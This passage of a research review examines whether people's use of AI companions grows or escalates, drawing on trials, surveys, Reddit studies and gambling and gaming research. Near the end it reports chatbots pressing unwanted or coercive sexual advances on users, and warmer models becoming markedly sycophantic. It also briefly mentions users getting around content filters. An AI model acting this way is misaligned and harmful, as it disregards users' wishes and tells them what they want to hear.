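Studies of teenagers also link some kinds of gaming to later gambling. Science Media Centre Spain's *Adolescents who play video games with loot boxes and other gambling-like elements* (2025) describes a one-year study of more than 500 Belgian adolescents, in which those who used gambling-like features in games were more likely to gamble for money later. In an Irish cohort, *Kid gamers to adult gamblers?* links online gaming at 17 to 1.4 times the odds of more frequent online gambling at 20, but finds no such link for computer gaming at nine.

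Self-selection could produce this whole pattern. Someone who enjoys chance may buy loot boxes at 15 because they are available and gamble at 19 because it has become legal. Comparing loot boxes with direct purchases doesn't remove this problem, because people who enjoy chance would choose loot boxes in particular. Brooks and Clark also found a link in the other direction. Among people who had not used loot boxes, those with more mistaken beliefs about gambling later spent more on them.

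*No effect of short term exposure to gambling like reward systems* reports an experiment in which brief exposure to gambling-like rewards in a game did not change how much risk people took afterward. Months of buying loot boxes could still have an effect that one session doesn't. On present evidence, loot box spending helps predict who may gamble later. It may also contribute to gambling, but nobody has shown how much.

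### From games to companions

Updates make it hard to detect tolerance in users of video games or AI companions. If a user's hours rise after a game adds a new chapter or a companion gets a better model, novelty explains the rise at least as well as tolerance does. Researchers would need to check whether hours also rise in months without updates.

The gaming evidence is also a reason to ask what companion use displaces and whether the user feels driven to it. Playing time is somewhat informative, since longer hours predicted later gaming disorder in Germany. But a company that flagged every heavy user would mostly flag people like Tom. Many gaming problems also ease without treatment, so if users improved after a company warned them, that alone would not show that the warning worked.

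The social side of gaming is less comparable to using an AI companion. Tom's sessions grew because his friends wanted to play, but those friends go to bed, get bored and might ask why he looks tired. A chatbot companion is always available. The game records also come from adults, with a median age of 34 in the largest study, so they offer little reassurance about teenagers who become attached to a chatbot.

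## What happens when people use an AI companion for weeks or months?

In studies lasting from three weeks to a year, most people's use of AI companions stayed level or fell. In the largest trial, people grew more attached to a warmer chatbot than to a colder one, but it is less clear whether their attachment kept growing. None of these studies examined content escalation, so they provide little evidence about sexual use.

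### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

In the most informative trial, Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Another 1,506 people from the same online panel had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

Kirk and colleagues wanted to control how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Written instructions such as "be warm" are unreliable because a user can ask the chatbot to behave differently, so they changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. From about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding, they worked out a direction in those numbers that makes relationship-seeking replies more likely. Adding this direction made the model (Meta's Llama 3.1) warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder. They used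 strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models given written instructions shifted by about four points.

The study also randomly assigned half the participants to talk about emotional and personal matters and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, it randomly assigned half to a chatbot with a memory of their earlier conversations.

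After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they rated the warm chatbots (strengths 0.5 and 1) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm chatbots had fallen by about 3 points (0.17 per session) and ratings of the cold ones had risen by nearly 4 (0.19 per session), so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold chatbots more engaging. People did get used to warmth, but the effect was small. They found warm and cold chatbots equally helpful throughout.

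People liked the moderately warm chatbot (strength 0.5) most and became most attached to it, while the warmest one put some of them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 had a strength of about 0.28, not far below the most appealing setting.

Every Friday, participants also rated their attachment. Those with warm chatbots scored about 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over, and 10 points higher on feeling understood. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the groups, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. Feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week. By the end, people who had talked to warm chatbots rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to cold ones, after adjusting for their ratings at the start. Emotional conversations raised this rating by 7.5 points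 compared with political ones. A single session had no clear effect on the rating a month later.

None of this improved people's well-being. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general well-being before and after the month. The estimated effect of warmth on emotional health was zero, with a plausible range of 0.05 standard deviations either way, which rules out any sizable benefit or harm to the average person from five to ten minutes a day. People who discussed their emotions ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations.

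Memory made little difference. The chatbots with memory worked from written summaries of earlier conversations, and participants rated their memory at 84 out of 100, against 33 for the chatbots without it. But memory had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable people found the chatbot, or on their psychological health. It made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points) and AI as slightly more conscious (4.5 points). Memory may have added little partly because warm chatbots already feel personal. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm version rated it 13 points more personalized than those with a cold one.

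Of these trials, only this one varied personalization, and the personalization was modest. The summaries covered at most twenty short conversations, and participants could not pick a character or adjust its personality. A companion that someone has designed for themselves and talked to for two years could have a stronger effect.

### Wanting it more while liking it less

Kirk and colleagues also estimated trends in each person's liking and wanting. They measured liking with the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting with the weekly sadness ratings. They then sorted people by whether each trend rose or fell.

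| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23% whose sadness rose while their liking fell as showing signs of dependency. Warm chatbots made this pattern more common. The published odds ratio implies that about 25% of people with warm chatbots showed it, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. The difference is a little over 4 percentage points, so about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one (1 ÷ 0.043). Kirk and colleagues report this figure as the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology. It was 11 when they compared people who had emotional conversations with a warm chatbot, of whom about 27% showed the pattern, with people who had political conversations with a cold one, of whom about 18%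 did.

These numbers are less certain than they look. Kirk and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, and the result for warmth alone (p = 0.025) is borderline by the usual two-sided test. A rough calculation from that p-value gives a 95% range for the number needed to harm from about 12 up, with no upper limit. For warmth and emotional talk together, the range is roughly 7 to 34.

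"Harm" here also means only that a participant's sadness rose while their liking fell. Sadness rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would have shown both (0.68 × 0.41). The actual figure was 23%, which is lower than chance would produce. Liking and wanting mostly moved together, and the 23% may not be a distinct group at risk.

A bigger problem is that the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Each Friday, they rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays, this meant a weekend's break, but on the fourth it meant losing access. If someone answered 30, 30, 30 and 45, a straight line through those answers would rise by 4.5 points a week, although nothing changed until the end. The method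 also pulls uncertain individual trends towards the average trend, which was upward, so it probably counted some people with no clear trend among those whose sadness rose.

Sadness at a final parting is still a sign of attachment, and people with warm chatbots felt more of it. Because people were randomly assigned to their chatbots, that difference is good evidence that warmth causes attachment. But we can't tell from four weekly answers, with a jump in the last one, whether attachment would have kept growing if the conversations had continued.

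Comparisons between the four-week group and the single-session group are weaker still. At the end of each study, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could leave at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took extra time but earned no extra pay. In the four-week group, 44% stayed, and the odds of staying were twice those in the single-session group. But participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies, and people willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday for a month may have been more inclined to say goodbye to one from the start.

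### When people could talk for as long as they liked

Kirk and colleagues fixed the length of the conversations, so their trial couldn't show whether use grows. A trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI comes closer. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 981 people a ChatGPT account for 28 days and asked them to use it for at least five minutes a day, and for longer if they wanted. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic.

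Use didn't grow. Average daily use was 5.3 minutes and varied little over the four weeks. The heaviest user averaged about 28 minutes a day. The type of chatbot affected how long people talked. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Some of the gap between text and voice may be the time it takes to listen to an answer, so the gap between the two voices is a better guide to the effect of an engaging manner. That gap was only about 36 seconds a day.

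Most participants seem to have treated the conversations as a task they were paid $100 to do. Nearly three-quarters had never used a companion chatbot, and those who already used ChatGPT could keep using their own accounts for anything that mattered to them. The trial is therefore good evidence that a few minutes a day with a chatbot doesn't by itself make people want more, but weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion.

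People who spent more time talking to the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness during the month may have led some to talk more. The researchers also took the starting scores for dependence at the end of the first week, so those scores already include any increase during that week.

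Loneliness and time with other people both fell slightly on average. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

In OpenAI's *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, its spoken conversation feature, for three months without assigning them tasks. Automated classifiers checked each conversation for emotional cues, such as pet names, expressions of affection or requests for support. Most users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, while a few triggered them in more than half of their conversations. The researchers fitted a trend for each person who had used the feature on at least 14 days. Most trends were flat or downward, but emotional cues increased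 for a small group.

Part of the downward drift may come from how the company chose these users. People entered the group on a day when they were among the 1,000 heaviest users, and many were probably at a temporary peak, like the heaviest poker players in the gambling research. The feature was also only a few months old, so some may have been trying it out. Some users' emotional cues increased, and Phang and colleagues say they can't tell whether the chatbot or something in the person's life was responsible.

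### Replika compared with word games

Neither of the large trials randomly assigned a group to do something other than talk to AI. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did, assigning 183 people at random either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants uploaded screenshots as proof.

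At the end of the trial, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily task had affected their relationships. But each group had fewer than 80 people by then, so it had a good chance of detecting only fairly large differences, of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

Replika users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game players, averaging 1.95 against 1.46 on day 7 and 1.94 against 1.49 on day 14 on a five-point scale. The gap was no longer significant on day 21. If Replika had been increasing this desire, the gap should have widened. A novelty effect that wore off would fit the pattern better, although the earlier gap could also be due to chance in a small sample.

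People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40), and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their social lives, mostly positive. Loneliness at the start didn't predict how humanlike people found it. Guingrich and Graziano argue that people with a strong desire to connect are therefore the most open to influence from a companion. But participants judged the effects on their social lives themselves, and their scores on a separate scale of social health showed no such link.

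### A year on Character.AI

Studies of existing users can cover longer periods. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI and questioned 439 of them again about a year later. All had used it for more than a month before the first survey, and half for more than a year. The study therefore missed any early growth in their use, as well as people who quit within weeks.

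Of the 439 people who returned a year later, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People whose initial use was one standard deviation above average had about twice the odds of still using them as people with average use. Those who started as heavier users also tended to remain heavier users than others, although the link was moderate (0.43, where 1 would mean that differences between people carried over completely).

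This shows that habits last, but it doesn't show that they grow. Average daily time fell from 2.7 to 2.2 on a scale where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes and 3 means 31 to 60. Users' agreement that they would be sorry if the characters were no longer available fell from 5.0 to 4.5 out of 7, and their agreement that they felt out of touch without them fell from 3.5 to 2.7. Some of the fall is because the earlier averages include people who never returned, and those people tended to be heavier users.

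Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described a romantic or intimate partner went from 11 to 12 (3.3% to 3.6%), and the share describing a supportive companion rose from 40% to 42%. The number whose descriptions suggested any companionship rose more, from 173 to 217 (52% to 66%). These relationships may really have deepened, but a language model sorted the answers, which were only a few keywords long, and more people described several kinds of use in the second survey than in the first.

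Zhang and colleagues conclude that heavy use and companionship reinforce each other. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship, after allowing for their earlier companionship use. The evidence for the reverse is weaker. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots later used them more intensively, but the link was nearly zero (0.03) when the researchers identified companionship from people's own descriptions instead.

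They also found that sustained use was associated with lower well-being, which they attribute mainly to heavier users spending less time with others in person. They estimate, though, that this accounts for less than half of the link. Early use had only a tiny effect through continued use, of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with other people at the same time, so it can't show whether chatbots replaced company or whether people who already had less company turned to chatbots.

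Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn examined that question of direction in a longitudinal study, *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?* (2026). Zhang and colleagues cite it among research linking companion use to problems such as greater loneliness and less offline contact.

### Early signals of problematic use

Researchers have only begun to study who develops problematic use. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, contacted people who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Some participants talked to an AI chatbot for at least ten minutes a day about personal struggles, stress and similar matters, while the others carried on as usual. The chatbot users became more attached, but neither group became measurably more dependent.

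A year later, 114 of the 149 participants answered another survey, and the researchers found no lasting difference between the groups. Five weeks of assigned emotional conversations apparently did not start a growing habit.

People who were one standard deviation more motivated to use AI, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, scored about 0.4 points higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for about 60% of this link, and how often people used it accounted for about 18%. Suh and colleagues conclude that a drift towards emotional use is a better warning sign than frequency.

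That conclusion goes beyond their data. They asked about emotional use only in the final survey, so they couldn't observe anyone drifting towards it. The problematic use scale also covers turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety, so the two measures partly overlap. And because the researchers measured problematic use only once, some people may already have had the problem when they described their motives. Problematic use was also rare, with only seven of the 114 participants scoring above the midpoint of the scale, and only three participants were under 26.

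### Who drops out

Every one of these studies lost participants, but some lost far more than others.

| Study | Began | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues (four-week group) | 1,996 | 1,820 | 91% |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 155 | 85% |
| Suh and colleagues | 149 | 114 | 77% |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 | 981 | 39% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |

Dropout matters most when the people who leave differ from those who stay. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, about the same share of people dropped out whichever chatbot they had, so the comparison between warm and cold chatbots remains fair. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, three in five of those recruited did not finish. Average use stayed flat at about five minutes a day among people who kept up daily conversations and questionnaires for a month. If many of the others left out of boredom, use among everyone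 who started would have fallen.

Most of the Character.AI participants who dropped out were no longer active on Prolific, the survey site used to recruit them. They made up about 60% of the original sample. Of the roughly 480 people the researchers could still reach, more than 90% took part again. However, heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about the people who did not return.

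Between 9% and 72% of the original 1,182 people had stopped using the service, depending on whether everyone who dropped out of the study was still using it or had stopped. Among those who came back to the study, 25% had stopped. The loss of heavy users from the study is a bigger problem, because any minority whose use escalates would probably be among them.

### Where the results conflict

Two trials seem to give conflicting results on whether warmth makes people dependent, but the MIT and OpenAI trial isn't a good test of warmth because it mostly compared speech with writing. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots produced more attachment than cold ones. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who used text, after adjusting for time spent. But the text chatbot wasn't cold, since Fang and colleagues classed 47% of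 its messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral voice. Adjusting for time spent also removes part of any effect that works by keeping people talking.

The results for emotional conversations are harder to reconcile. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed their emotions relied on the chatbot more than those who debated policy, by almost 9 points out of 100. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people assigned personal topics than among those who could talk about anything. Some of this difference may come from the questions, because Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance included wishing between sessions to talk to the AI about problems, and someone who spent the week debating policy has less reason to say yes. The comparison groups also differed, since people with no set topic could talk about their feelings too.

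Researchers who randomly assigned whether people talked to a chatbot, or how warm it was, found little or no effect on loneliness or mental health. When people chose how much to use one, heavier users were generally worse off. This could be because lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. Heavy use could also cause harm that the trials missed, since trial participants mostly talked for five to ten minutes a day, while some Character.AI users reported more than three hours. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some heavy companion users to cut back for a few months.

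## What is known about sexual use of AI companions?

Many people use AI companions for romantic or sexual role-play, but estimates of how many vary widely, and no published study seems to have tracked how the sexual content of individual users' chats changes over time. The trials of companions measured how long people used them, how much they liked them and how attached they became. Research on sexual use has mostly relied on one-off surveys, forum posts and the descriptions people write when creating chatbots. These sources show what some users want and complain about, but not whether their tastes have changed.

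### How common sexual use is

*Technically Love* (Chang, Huh–Yoo and Razi, 2026) cites a survey in which as many as 19% of US adults had used AI for romantic or sexual purposes. Elon University's survey found that a little over 2% of adult internet users had used AI for romantic chat in the past six months. Much of the gap probably comes from the questions, since the 19% seems to include anyone who had ever tried it. Neither figure separates sexual use from romantic use.

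Surveys of young adults give higher figures. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) cites a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30, in which 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly talked to a chatbot that simulated a romantic partner. Another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one. But many people who try a companion don't keep using it. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 20.2% of respondents had used a companion platform such as Replika or Character.AI, but almost a third of those had done so only once or twice. About 9% of all respondents used one at least weekly. These users weren't asked whether their chats were sexual.

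Romance is much more common on services built for role-play. Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, collected the public descriptions of 5.8 million Character.AI bots and classified 2,468 of them. Of the 1,468 most popular, 63% set up an intimate relationship with the user, as did 51% of a random sample of 1,000. These relationships ranged from marriage to a secret crush, and the category included some characters whose creators had only called them flirty. The figures reflect what creators intended, not what happened in the chats. Character.AI filters out sexual acts, though inconsistently, so many of these bots may never have had an explicit conversation.

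Violence also featured in 22% of the popular bots' descriptions, compared with 12% of the random ones. Kieserman and colleagues measured popularity by adding up every user's messages and votes, so this difference doesn't show whether individual users moved towards harsher material over time. The result would be the same if thousands of people chose a mafia boss on their first day because they already liked mafia romance novels.

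Chat histories are better evidence than survey answers. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, 237 of whom donated their chat histories. Only 11.8% of those surveyed gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of the donated sessions, and role-play about illicit or taboo scenarios in 31%. Romance wasn't limited to a few enthusiasts, since it came up in the chats of 79% of the donors who said they mainly used chatbots for entertainment.

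Those percentages could be too high or too low. Sessions averaged about 100 messages, and a session counted if the theme came up in it, so a few flirtatious lines could have put a long adventure story into the 68%. But only about a fifth of participants donated their chats, and people with the most explicit histories may have been the least willing to.

In public discussion, by contrast, sex is seldom the main topic. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to sort 5,504 Reddit posts from communities for users of AI companions. Of the 970 posts that were mainly about the writer's relationship with their own bot, 73 (7.5%) focused on sex, while companionship and romance each accounted for about 46%. The share of relationships that are sexual could be higher, because each post got a single main topic, and a post about a loving partner that also mentioned sex counted as romance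 or companionship. Fabes also found the posts by searching for 21 phrases such as "soulmate" and "my Replika", none of which was about sex. Some forums ban explicit material, and people may not want to discuss their sex lives with strangers.

The 7.5% figure therefore probably underestimates sexual use, and the 63% and 68% figures overestimate it because they include romance without sex. None of them can be used to estimate sexual use in the general population.

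### What people who feel addicted describe

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their chatbot use as addictive. In 23 of them, the compulsive use was sexual.

The "genie" in the title refers to the idea that users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort. One person who wrote sexual stories with ChatGPT described godlike control over a simulated world, and had spent a lot of time learning to get around its safeguards. Another had played out a scenario they didn't think they could have found anywhere else because it was so unusual. Someone replied that pornography sites didn't have what they were looking for either. Another user spent 25 minutes in a doctor's waiting room on a roleplay in which a character whipped and beat them. They enjoyed it, then felt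 guilty and sick and deleted the app.

Most of these people seem to have found something that matched a taste they already had. Someone who finds a rare scenario hasn't necessarily grown tired of common ones. The account closest to content escalation came from a user who was frustrated by Character.AI's filters, moved to an unfiltered service and soon developed what they called a masturbation addiction. But this person already wanted explicit chats before switching, so records from the two services would show a move from mild to explicit material even if the user's wishes had never changed. The user also said that what mattered was feeling included and being with the character, which sounds more like attachment than satiation.

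Shen and colleagues drew on the psychologist Mark Griffiths's six-component model of addiction. Five components were common in the posts: preoccupation, conflict with the rest of life, relapse, withdrawal and using the activity to change one's mood. The sixth, tolerance, isn't in their table of symptoms. People may not have mentioned it, or the coders may have found it hard to tell apart from preoccupation, the most common symptom. Either way, the study is not evidence that compulsive users generally came to need longer or more extreme chats.

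Shen and colleagues sorted the cases into three types of addiction by how people related to the chatbot. Some escaped into fictional worlds (125 cases), some became attached to the bot as if it were a person (86), and some could not stop asking it questions (13). The researchers saw sexual use as something people do with a chatbot rather than a distinct way of relating to one, so they did not make it a fourth type. The 23 posts about sex weren't strongly linked to any of the three types, but they are too few to rule out a link. The distinction between types matters because a lonely person whose companion has become a sexual partner may need different help from someone who writes erotic fantasies for hours.

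These posts can't show how common compulsive sexual use is. Shen and colleagues searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only posts by people who said they had the problem, so users without it could not appear. Character.AI alone has more than 20 million active users, and nobody knows how many of them feel they have the problem. The share of sexual cases, 23 of 334 (7%), applies only to people willing to write about their problem publicly.

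*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) has a wider sample but a similar problem. It examined 1,506 posts from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, and found mentions of emotional dependence or addiction in 9.5% of them and no mention of harm in 71%. These are shares of posts, not of people, and someone who has happily stopped using a companion has little reason to post there.

### When the chatbot makes the first move

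Chatbots sometimes escalate when the user doesn't want them to. Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 Reddit posts, mostly about Character.AI, and found a small group of users who complained that bots kept steering ordinary role-play towards romance or sex. One user complimented a character once and received a marriage proposal. Others encountered flirtation in stories about parents and children, and another shared a screenshot of a coercive sexual scene with a warning for other survivors of assault.

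Chang and colleagues found similar complaints in 3,292 posts by people who described romantic relationships with AI, including reports of persistent or abrupt sexual advances. One user asked why a character they had created had become sexually coercive, and wondered whether describing him as "possessive" had caused it. That seems plausible, since a language model continues a story in line with the descriptions it is given. About 20% of the posts concerned risky or unwanted behavior by bots, but this category also included forgotten names and nonsensical replies, so the share about sexual advances must be smaller.

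In Kieserman and colleagues' sample, users complained far more often about too little sex than about too much. They found it annoying when filters cut off replies in the middle of a scene, and they traded advice on getting around the filters.

A bot's unwanted advances aren't content escalation by the user, but the two can look the same in a company's records. Suppose a researcher scores each message from 0 (not sexual) to 5 (extreme). In one session, a user and a bot write four messages each, all scoring 1. In the next session, the user's four messages still score 1, but the bot's score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The session average has risen from 1 to 1.75, although the user hasn't asked for anything new.

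A bot's advances could still change what a user wants. Someone who goes along with a rougher scene may find they like it, or may only be keeping the story going. If they ask for rougher material in the next session before the bot suggests any, that would be better evidence that their preferences have changed.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

In February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority. Fabes reports that many users posted on Reddit about grief and betrayal, one of them in tears after a last loving conversation, and that the forum's moderators posted suicide prevention resources. The company's chief executive later acknowledged that users' companions had lost their personalities. Within weeks, Replika began restoring the feature for some users.

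The episode shows that some people were deeply attached to their companions, and that a company can cause distress by changing its software overnight. It doesn't show that they had become dependent on sexual content. Replika removed the sex and, as users saw it, the partner's personality at the same time, so nobody can tell from the posts which loss hurt more. Chang and colleagues found that users often treat a new filter as a change in their partner's character. Another service that offered explicit material should have helped people who mainly missed that material, but it would have helped much less if they were grieving for a particular partner.

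The posts also don't show that anyone's attachment or sexual use had been growing. People could have been just as upset if their use of Replika hadn't changed since their first month. The posts came from people upset enough to write, and some of them were probably also angry about losing a feature they had paid for.

We could have learned more from Replika's own records, because the removal gave users a break from erotic scenes. Users who were content with milder scenes when the feature returned had probably been habituated before then. Replika doesn't appear to have published a comparison of chats from before and after the break.

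### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI came close to offering erotic chat to a much larger audience. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to have sexually explicit conversations with ChatGPT. He told critics that the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The company planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to the first quarter of 2026. The feature would have been limited to text, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

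In January 2026, all eight members of OpenAI's council on well-being and AI opposed the plan, warning that AI erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". Staff also raised concerns about compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

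At one point, OpenAI's age-checking system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors expected little profit and a large risk to the company's reputation.

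In late March 2026, OpenAI put the feature on hold indefinitely, saying it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (The Star, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026). In early September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that the feature still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. The feature does not seem to have launched since.

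The advisers' worry about dependence is reasonable, but no trial seems to have tested whether sexual chats cause it. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations made people rely on a chatbot more than political ones did. Sexual conversations might have a similar or stronger effect, or a weaker one if people treat them like pornography and close the app afterwards. There is even less direct evidence for the staff's worry about a drift to extreme content. Shelving the feature didn't end sexual use of OpenAI's models, since some participants in Shen and colleagues' study were already getting explicit stories from them.

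### The study that is missing

The existing data can't easily replace a study that follows the same users. In Chang and colleagues' dataset, 91% of people posted only once, so changes in the posts over eight years mostly reflect different people writing about different things. Donated chats are more promising because they contain each user's messages in order. But most donors had probably used the service for months before anyone studied them, so a researcher would need their history from the first day.

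A useful study would recruit adults in their first week on a service that allows explicit chats and follow them for at least a year. With their consent, software would score every message for explicitness and violence, separately for the user and the bot, and record who introduced each new theme. Every month, participants would rate how much they still enjoyed their earlier scenarios, how strongly they wanted to return and how attached they felt. They would also report their use of pornography and other chatbots, because someone may switch services to get around a filter. Researchers would need a plan for handling illegal material before they opened any logs.

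The monthly ratings would help separate satiation from wide interests by showing whether users who asked for stronger scenarios had stopped enjoying the old ones. If the bot was responsible for the escalation, its messages would become more extreme before the user's did.

Researchers could test whether the software itself causes escalation by randomly assigning participants to either the ordinary version or one that never goes further than the user has. Such a trial would avoid the main ethical problem, because it would remove a possible risk for some people without exposing anyone to a new one.

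The study would have to be large. If 5% of users escalate, researchers need 1,000 people to finish to observe 50 who do. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups with rates of 5% and 8%, they would need about 1,060 people to finish in each group. Only 37% of participants came back after a year in the Character.AI study, and at that rate the trial would have to recruit nearly 6,000 people. A company with millions of users could do that, but an academic team would probably need such a company's help.

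## What can the older evidence predict about personalized AI companions?

No one has tracked people's sexual use of AI companions from their first day, so predictions have to draw on research into other products. Pornography, gambling and video games each share some features with AI companions, but none adapts as closely to one person. Older research is therefore fairly good at predicting how much people will use companions, but it is a poor guide to how personalization will affect them. The closest tests of personalization are experiments on recommendation systems, which choose the videos or posts each person sees.

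### The products compared

The last two columns of the table give the direction in which each feature probably pushes companion users, and whether anyone has tested it.

| Feature | Pornography | Gambling | Video games | AI companions | Likely push in companions | Tested with companions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of novelty | Almost endless, but made for a broad audience | New events and draws, same kind of reward | Comes with updates and new titles | New replies, scenes and characters on request | Towards longer use, and away from any need for stronger material | No |
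| Fit to the user's taste | Search, categories and recommendations | Little beyond the choice of game and odds | Choice of game, some adjustable difficulty | Close fit through memory, instructions and chosen characters | Towards longer use; unclear for content | Memory only, with little effect in a month |
| Money at stake | Usually little | Always | Sometimes, as with loot boxes | Usually a flat fee, sometimes a charge per message | Away from loss chasing, but with no financial warning | No |
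| User as co-author | Rare | No | In some games | In every conversation | Either way, since the user helps set the limits | No |
| Partner that responds and remembers | Rare, mainly live performers | No | Human teammates | At any hour | Towards deeper attachment | Yes for warmth, which raised attachment |
| Provider can change the product | Changes what the site recommends | Changes odds, offers and speed | Changes rules and rewards | Changes personality, memory and limits overnight | Either way, depending on the change | Only goodbye messages, in single sessions |

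Companions differ most from the older products in how these features combine. Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026), in *The User-In-Context Framework*, argue that a user's 500th conversation is with a meaningfully different chatbot from the tenth, because the user's own messages have shaped it. They propose this as a way to organize research and have not tested it. But people with AI partners do deliberately shape their companions, which a gambler can't do with a slot machine. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a survey of people recruited mainly from online communities for such relationships, describes how they create a companion, maintain it and recover it after something has changed.

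### Two arguments about exact fit

People often stop using something because it runs out, gets dull or becomes inconvenient. A series ends, finding a good video takes too long, or the friend they are messaging goes to bed. According to one argument, a companion with endless new replies tailored to the user's taste removes these stopping points.

In the first section's example, Marta gave up her companion once a session was worth less to her than a call to a friend. If she changes character every seven sessions, her enjoyment never falls below about 55 units, so she never comes to prefer the call, which is worth 40. She doesn't spend more time each evening, but boredom no longer ends the habit. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why use might last than of why it would keep growing.

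A human partner can also stop escalation by saying no. Kirk and colleagues found that making their model warmer also made it more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at the coldest setting they tried to 89% at the warmest. A companion that agrees with everything might go along with a harsher scene that a human partner would refuse.

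The opposite argument is that a user who can describe a scene and get it in seconds has less reason to browse, and browsing is how people come across new material. Someone who can't find a particular scene has to look through material made for other tastes. Some of it will be more extreme, and a few users will discover that they like it. Accidental exposure does happen, since most people in Napier's survey who had seen child abuse material had first come across it unintentionally.

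Both arguments could be right, because the first is about time and the second is about content. A user might spend years with a companion and never ask for anything stronger. The second argument would fail if people quickly tired even of scenes that matched their tastes exactly, or if bots introduced stronger material themselves, as some users complain they do. Because users co-write scenes, they can also make one more extreme by typing a sentence, without having to find stronger material elsewhere.

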